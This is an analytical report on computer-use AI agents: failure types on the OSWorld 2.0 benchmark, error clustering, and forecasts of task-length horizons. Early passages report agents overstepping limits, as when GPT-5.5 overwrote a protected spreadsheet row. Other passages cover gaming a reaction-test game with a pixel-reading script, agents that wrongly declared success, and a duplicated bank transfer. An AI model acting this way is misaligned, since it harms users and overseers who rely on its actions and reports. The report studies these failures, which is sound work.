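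*OSWORLD 2.0* identifies keeping track of the task, rather than clicking or writing code, as the main weakness of agents in 2026. In one task, the agent fills in purchase orders while colleagues send messages that grant an exception, raise the hardware budget and change the approved supplier. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 left that row intact but missed a late approval. In another task, both models turned an engineering drawing into a plausible-looking 3D bracket with the wrong geometry.

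XLANG Lab also had GPT-5.5 label the runs of four models, including its own, using written reports that included each run's final outcome and scoring feedback. People then checked the labels. A run could receive several labels, and the table shows how many of each model's 108 runs received each one.

| Label | MiniMax M3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread or missed something on the screen | 61.1% | 52.8% | 20.4% | 46.3% |
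| Drifted from the goal or lost constraints | 81.5% | 41.7% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| Repeated retries without progress | 95.4% | 81.5% | 56.5% | 90.7% |
| Stopped early or wrongly declared success | 75.0% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Final state not exactly as required | 95.4% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Possible fault in the scoring or environment | 30.6% | 42.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% |

Trouble with the screen still affected about half the runs of both Claude models. GPT-5.5's lower figure may come partly from avoiding the screen. It worked mainly through code, files or application interfaces in 77 runs, compared with 15 for Opus 4.7. To pass a browser game meant to test quick reactions, it added a script that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys.

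Individual actions seem to have become much more reliable. The 2024 failures might suggest that a 15-step run had a 75% chance of containing a misclick, which would mean an error rate of about 9% per step. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps, and a 46% chance of trouble over that many steps implies a rate of about 0.2% per step. The true improvement is probably smaller, because the 2026 labelling instructions excluded single incidental actions. A misclick that the agent corrected at once would count in the 2024 figure but not in the 2026 one.

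Some labels describe the outcome more than its cause. MiniMax M3 failed to complete 103 tasks, and 103 of its runs received the label for an inexact final state. For each of the other models, the two counts differ by at most two. The label for stopping early is also hard to separate from failure, because the labelling model had access to the score, and any agent that ends a run with work missing has in some sense stopped too early.

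XLANG Lab concludes that agents are weakest where a task depends on hidden or changing information, but the scores alone don't show this clearly. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed three of the ten tasks in which new messages arrived partway through, about twice their overall completion rate. On the 43 tasks that required keeping track of many items, their partial scores were slightly above their averages. XLANG Lab warns that such scores also reflect unrelated failures and shortcuts. Its conclusion therefore depends mostly on its reading of the runs, and each model ran each task only once. The labels can't show that lost information caused more failures than anything else.

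### Little time spent on repair

XLANG Lab also divided the runs into five-step stretches and sorted the agents' activity into fifteen kinds. Locating things on the screen took up 15.5% of activity, working out how to use tools 13.8%, extracting information 12.8% and checking results 9.8%. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% for every model. For Opus 4.7, recovery took less than 2% and repair about 3%, together roughly three of the 64 stretches in an average run.

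A low figure like this could mean that the agent made few errors, fixed them quickly, or failed to notice them. Suppose two agents each take 300 steps. One makes two mistakes and fixes both, while the other makes twenty but notices and fixes only two. If each fix takes five steps, both agents spend about 3% of their steps on repair, but the second finishes with eighteen uncorrected errors.

GPT-5.5 failed to complete 94 of the 108 tasks. The step limit was a serious obstacle in only one of its runs, so it usually stopped with steps left that it could have used to look for mistakes. This fits poor error detection better than a lack of errors to repair.

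Agents can also notice a mistake and still fail the task. An agent that doesn't know how to build the bracket correctly may see that the geometry is wrong but be unable to fix it. XLANG Lab also describes agents that noticed a problem but didn't change their plan. Some lost credit was not the agent's fault. In a visa application, Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, asked the user for a new one, checked it and submitted the form, but the run still lost credit because of a problem in the scoring.

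The activity figures may also miss much of the repair. MiniMax M3 spent less than 5% of its activity on recovery and less than 5% on repair, yet searching, retries and changes of strategy dominated 43% of its runs according to the paper's appendix, or 24% according to its main text. An agent that reopens a menu to correct a setting is both repairing a mistake and locating things on the screen, so a labeller could reasonably choose either category. A misclick corrected with one keystroke would also be easy to miss in a five-step stretch.

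No comparable measurement exists for the agents of 2024 or 2025, so these figures can't show whether newer agents repair more of their errors. Even if newer agents were found to spend more time on repair, the reason could be that they make more mistakes.

### Do errors occur independently?

The gap between partial and full completion gives another clue about how errors arise. Claude Opus 4.8, with batched actions, had a partial score of 54.8% on OSWorld 2.0 and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. A task has about 27 checkpoints. If the agent had met each one with a probability of 54.8%, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all of them would have been

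0.548^27 ≈ 0.00000009

or about one in eleven million. To complete 20.6% of tasks with independent checkpoints, it would have had to meet each one 94.3% of the time, and its partial score would then have been about 94%. Tasks differ in their number of checkpoints, and some checkpoints carry more weight than others, but this can't plausibly account for so large a gap. Errors must therefore cluster in particular runs, with many in some and none in others.

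One explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. Opus 4.8 would get these two scores if it met every checkpoint on a fifth of the tasks and about 43% of checkpoints on the rest. Its per-step error rate would then vary greatly from task to task.

Clustering could also arise because one error leads to others. An agent that misses a change of supplier may enter the wrong supplier, price and total, failing three checkpoints through one mistake. In the extreme case, an agent meets its checkpoints in order until its first uncorrected error, then fails all the rest. If the chance of such an error is the same at every checkpoint, the partial score can be calculated from the completion rate. The table compares these predicted scores with the actual ones, including Anthropic's later result for Claude Fable 5.1.

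| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Partial score if the first error ruins the rest | Average score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 29% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 35% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 41% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched actions | 20.6% | 54.8% | 49% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 66% | 62% |

For the first four models, this simple account comes within about eight points of the actual score. The check therefore rules out a uniform error rate if each mistake causes only one checkpoint to fail, but not if one mistake can ruin everything after it. Repeated runs would help distinguish spreading errors from unequal tasks, because random errors that spread should ruin different tasks in different runs.

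Other results indicate that differences between tasks are probably at least part of the explanation. These differences were large and stable across GPT-5's ten runs of the original OSWorld tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, the successes of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were also spread more evenly over the first three time bands than a constant hazard would predict.

The newest models may complete more of the work on tasks they fail (last column). Fable 5.1 earned about 62% of the credit on tasks it didn't complete, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8. Its failed runs apparently contained fewer errors, or errors that affected less of the task. Some of the difference probably comes from the August repairs to the benchmark.

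### Extra steps

*OSWorld-Human* found that the leading agents also took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary on the original OSWorld tasks. The best agent completed 42.5% of the tasks but scored 17.4% on the strictest measure of efficiency.

The table shows how much these extra steps would lower success if every step carried a 1% risk of an uncorrected error.

| Necessary steps | No extra steps | 1.4 times as many | 2.7 times as many |
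|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 75% | 58% |
| 100 | 37% | 24% | 7% |

If agents cut their steps from 2.7 to 1.4 times the number necessary at every task length, the curve relating task length to success would shift almost as far as if they halved their error rate.

More recent results suggest that agents now waste fewer actions. On phone tasks, GPT-5.5 took fewer unnecessary actions than GPT-5. OSWorld 2.0 has no human step counts for comparison, but Opus 4.8 averaged 191 single actions per task on it, compared with 318 for Opus 4.7.

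The two Opus models also show that some extra steps are riskier than others. If Opus 4.8 had made uncorrected errors at the same rate per action as Opus 4.7, its shorter runs alone would have raised completion from 13.9% to about 31%, assuming every run was of average length. Completion actually rose to 18.5%, so many of the actions that Opus 4.8 avoided were probably harmless or came in runs that would have failed anyway. Some extra steps also reduce risk, because the agent uses them to check its work. OpenAI's Operator took many more steps on websites than its rivals and still did better on the hard tasks.

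Checking for errors and repairing them takes longer late in a run. *OSWorld-Human* studied 37 OSWorld tasks and found that planning and reflection took up 75% to 94% of an agent's time. The agent reread its whole history at each step, so later steps could take three times as long as early ones. Setting up a restricted user account took it 50 steps and more than 40 minutes. An agent that finds an error near the end of a long task may also have few steps left to repair it.

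### Errors in the newest models

The models that Shen and colleagues tested on OS-Omni include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all newer than those in the OSWorld 2.0 analysis. The most frequent errors fell into four groups:

- clicking a neighbouring control or misreading a crowded screen
- losing copied information or forgetting a required file
- making the right change on the screen but not saving or sending it
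- acting before a program has loaded, or overlooking a dialog box or confirmation step

Misclicks are thus still among the common errors, at least when agents have to use the mouse. OS-Omni's desktop set-ups didn't let agents run shell commands or automate the clipboard, so they couldn't avoid the screen the way GPT-5.5 did on OSWorld 2.0. Shen and colleagues give no counts by error type or by model. The weakest of the nine models they tested solved no tasks, so some of these errors may be rare in the strongest ones.

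The set-up may also have caused some of the forgetting. By default, each model saw only the current screenshot and its three most recent steps, while people doing the same tasks needed about 68 steps on average. A figure the model had read ten steps earlier was no longer in view unless its recent notes repeated it. Running the same models with their full history would show how much of the forgetting comes from the models themselves.

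In two of the recorded failures, the agent repeated an action. In a simulated bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel-booking app, an agent made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and a required booking was missing. An agent that can't tell whether its first attempt went through may try again and cause an error while attempting to recover. In simple models of recovery, a repair returns the run to where it would have been without the error. After a duplicate transfer, however, the agent would first have to notice the second payment and then find a way to reverse it.

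## What each answer implies for forecasts

Forecasts of when agents will complete tasks of a given length usually start from the best agent's 50% time horizon and assume that it keeps doubling at a steady rate. That gives a date for 50% success. A date for 80% or 99% success also depends on the shape of the curve of success against task length, and on whether that shape stays the same as the horizon grows.

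A straight line between Claude Opus 4.8's scores on the two OSWorld benchmarks crosses 50% at a task length of about 15 minutes. If agents' 50% horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles every four months, it will reach two hours after three doublings, so agents should succeed on two-hour tasks half the time in 12 months.

### From 50% to 99%

Suppose that progress is a shift, so the curve keeps its shape. The further wait for a higher success rate S then depends on how far the horizon for S lies below the 50% horizon. With a constant hazard, that distance is

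doublings = log₂(ln 0.5 / ln S)

For a Weibull curve, we divide this by k. For a logistic curve, the distance is the log-odds of S divided by β. The table gives these distances in months for the two-hour task.

| Curve | From 50% to 80% | Reaches 80% after | From 50% to 99% | Reaches 99% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1.6 doublings (6.5 months) | 18.5 months | 6.1 doublings (24 months) | 36 months |
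| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 2.3 doublings (9.2 months) | 21 months | 7.7 doublings (31 months) | 43 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2.7 doublings (10.9 months) | 23 months | 10.2 doublings (41 months) | 53 months |

The curves give the same date for 50% success, but their dates differ by about four months at 80% and 16 months at 99%, and the gap at 99% could be larger. The 99% horizons from the Weibull and logistic curves that Hamilton fitted to METR's data differ by a factor of twenty, which is a gap of 17 months at this doubling time. Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

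The same formulas put the agent's 99% horizon today at 13 seconds with a constant hazard, 4 seconds on the logistic curve and less than a second on the Weibull curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Under a shift, time horizons at all success rates have the same doubling time. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than a two-hour task, so if horizons double every four months, agents reach 50%, 80% and 99% success on eight-hour tasks eight months after they do on two-hour tasks. For software, METR's 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

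### If the slope changes

If the 50% horizon stays at 15 minutes but β is 0.5 instead of 0.6, success on two-hour tasks, which are eight times the horizon, rises from 14% to 18%. Success on tasks an eighth as long as the horizon falls from 86% to 82%.

If the doubling time is the same, agents start succeeding at long tasks sooner under the flatter curve. A 16-hour task reaches 20% success after 13 months instead of 15. But going from 50% to 80% success on any task takes 11 months instead of 9, and going from 50% to 99% takes 37 instead of 31. The flatter curve therefore helps people who need an agent to succeed only occasionally and can easily check its work, while those who need it to succeed almost every time have to wait longer.

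If the slope keeps changing as the horizon grows, the horizon at each success rate has its own doubling time. The table compares two ways for the 50% horizon to reach two hours in a year. In the case where the slope flattens, β falls from 0.6 to 0.34 and success on one-minute tasks stays at 91%.

| Success rate | Horizon today | After a shift | After flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 minutes | 24 minutes | 7 minutes |
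| 50% | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 20% | 74 minutes | 10 hours | 34 hours |

After the shift, the horizon at every success rate has doubled three times. After the flattening, the 20% horizon has doubled every two and a half months, while the 80% horizon has doubled only about every ten months.

Improvement on short tasks can make forecasts for long tasks too optimistic. Suppose the agent's successor still succeeds on 14% of two-hour tasks, but β rises to 0.9 because it does better on short ones. Its 50% horizon doubles to 30 minutes. On a benchmark with equal numbers of tasks lasting 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, its average score rises from 73% to 89%. A forecaster who saw only the averages and assumed that β was still 0.6 would estimate the new horizon at almost an hour and expect the successor to complete 35% of two-hour tasks instead of 14%. The rise in the average doesn't show when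 success on two-hour tasks will improve.

### A test on research tasks

No one has published results for computer-use agents by task length, measured on the same tasks at regular intervals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar data for coding agents doing the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

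A forecaster who took the slope from the March figures and assumed a shift with a four-month doubling time would have predicted 50% and 33% for October, both within four percentage points of the actual results. This check was made with hindsight, and the mix of work may have changed over the seven months, but it shows that a simple shift can forecast well at success rates close to those already measured.

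We can't draw a clear conclusion about higher reliability from the same figures. In log-odds, the gap in success between the two task lengths shrank from 0.69 to 0.46, which looks like a flatter decline with length. On the ln(−ln success) scale, the gap hardly changed (0.33 to 0.30). If we represent each length band by its midpoint and extend a curve through the two points, the estimated growth in the 80% horizon depends on which curve we choose.

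| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, logistic | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon, logistic | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50% horizon, Weibull | 35 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon, Weibull | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely moved on the logistic curve but tripled on the Weibull curve. The choice of curve therefore matters for Naam's argument against forecasts based on METR's trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. Flattening would produce slow growth at 80% alongside fast growth at 50%. But an 80% horizon extrapolated beyond the measured success rates may reflect the choice of curve more than the agents' performance, so supporting the claim requires results on tasks short enough for agents to succeed 80% of the time.

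### How fast horizons double

The assumed doubling time of four months is close to METR's estimates for software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR published the following doubling times on 29 January 2026. The last two columns apply them to the two-hour example task, using a logistic curve with β = 0.6.

| Models included | Doubling time | 50% on two-hour tasks | 80% on two-hour tasks |
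|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 months | 34 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 13 months | 23 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 9 months | 15 months |

The choice of period moves the forecast for 80% success by 19 months, far more than the choice of curve did. The middle estimate also has a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. All three estimates predate METR's correction of its fitting procedure in March. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR in November, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

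Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 in the starting horizon moves every forecast date by almost five months. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, an untested bias that could affect the doubling time too.

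The forecaster also has to measure the task's length the same way METR does. METR's times come from people with little background on the task, like a new hire. If an experienced employee does a job in one hour and a newcomer would need two, two hours is the figure to compare with METR's horizons. Using one hour would make the forecast four months too early.

Equal doublings of human time need not be equally hard. METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AIs between 2 and 30 minutes, so Nguyen and Fithian consider a jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody has shown that computer-use tasks follow the same pattern, but if they did, the example agent would go from 15 to 30 minutes quickly and then slow down. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that the fitted curves don't use release dates. The steady doubling is a pattern in the results, and the model does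 not require it to continue.

### How earlier forecasts fared

In July 2025, METR found that computer-use horizons were growing at about the same rate as software horizons but were around two years behind. It estimated that the computer-use horizon in March 2025 was about a fiftieth of the roughly 100 minutes typical of software and reasoning tasks, or about two minutes. METR didn't know whether a domain with such short horizons would catch up or stagnate.

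So far it appears to have done neither. Opus 4.8's horizon of about 15 minutes in June 2026 is nearly three doublings above the two minutes of 15 months earlier, or one doubling about every five months. METR's January estimates put the software horizon at about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Software agents therefore passed 15 minutes 16 to 25 months before Opus 4.8 did in computer use.

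This check is loose because METR's starting figure rests on an assumed slope, and the later one on two benchmarks that differ in more than length. If a tenth of the short OSWorld tasks are faulty, Opus 4.8's horizon is about 23 minutes and the doubling time is just over four months. METR's conclusion calls OSWorld horizons about 100 times shorter, which suggests a 2025 horizon of one minute. If that is right, the doubling time is below four months even with the lower figure for Opus 4.8. All of these doubling times fall within the two to six months that METR found for software and reasoning. It is too early to test METR's suggestion that even domains like this one may reach horizons of days to weeks within five years.

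Forecasts of OSWorld's average score have also done fairly well. In a survey by AI Digest, 352 people predicted what the best score would be at the end of 2025. The best score at the time of the survey was 24.5%, and the median forecast was 60%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the result was 72.6%, corrected from an earlier 66.3%. About 86% of the forecasters' 80% confidence intervals contained the result. The cautious forecasters tended to argue that the tasks required understanding images, which was difficult for language models. Epoch AI thinks they gave this too much weight, since agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface.

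A smaller group made a more accurate forecast closer to the deadline. In June 2025, the median forecast of 11 people in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 72.3%.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) forecast a score of 65% by August 2025, which was slightly too optimistic about timing. *Checking in on AI-2027* dates the first higher score to 3 October, from GPT-5 in the Agent S3 scaffold. That system made ten attempts at each task and picked one, so its score overstates what a single attempt would achieve. *AI 2027* also predicted that computer-using agents would struggle to gain widespread use in 2025, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment, concludes that they did.

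The benchmark changed in July 2025, while all these forecasts were open, so part of their accuracy or error comes from the repaired tasks. The forecasts were also for an average score over mostly short tasks. Someone who predicted the 2025 score exactly would still have had little idea how an agent with that score would do on work lasting hours, because models with similar scores on short tasks can differ greatly on OSWorld 2.0.

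### What to ask of a benchmark

To tell a shift from a change of slope, a forecaster needs many tasks, with the result and the human time for each. Suppose task lengths are spread evenly over eight doublings centred on the agents' 50% horizon, and two agents attempt each task once. Distinguishing a β of 0.5 from one of 0.6 by two standard errors would take about 1,100 tasks, and distinguishing 0.4 from 0.6 would take about 260. METR's suite has 228 tasks, and *OSWORLD 2.0* has 108. Some of the noise would cancel because both agents would attempt the same tasks, but benchmarks of this size can still detect only large changes in slope.

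Repeated runs matter most for forecasts of high reliability. METR runs each task six times, but establishing that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure.

Estimating the long end of the curve requires tasks that are still difficult for the newest agents. When METR increased its tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR doesn't count a short job repeated many times as a long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people or agents could do them in parallel. A forecaster should check whether a benchmark's longest tasks are long only because they repeat a short job.

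Comparisons across model generations should use the same scaffold. METR ran five models on the same tasks with its old and new testing software. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes with the old and 164 with the new. The growth between the two models is therefore 3.7 doublings with the old software and 4.8 with the new. Much of that difference may be noise, but GPT-4o did score significantly better with the old software. Comparisons of computer-use agents should also hold the step limit and reasoning effort constant. Epoch AI's data on OSWorld 2.0 at least records both for each run, along with the tools and estimated cost.

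Evaluators should also rerun old agents whenever the tasks change. When METR revised its task suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed. If METR had compared GPT-4's old scores with GPT-5's new one, the trend would have reflected both progress and the change of tasks. METR could re-estimate only some of its earlier models, in part because others were no longer publicly available. The same problem will arise when a new computer-use benchmark is run on agents from 2024 and 2025.
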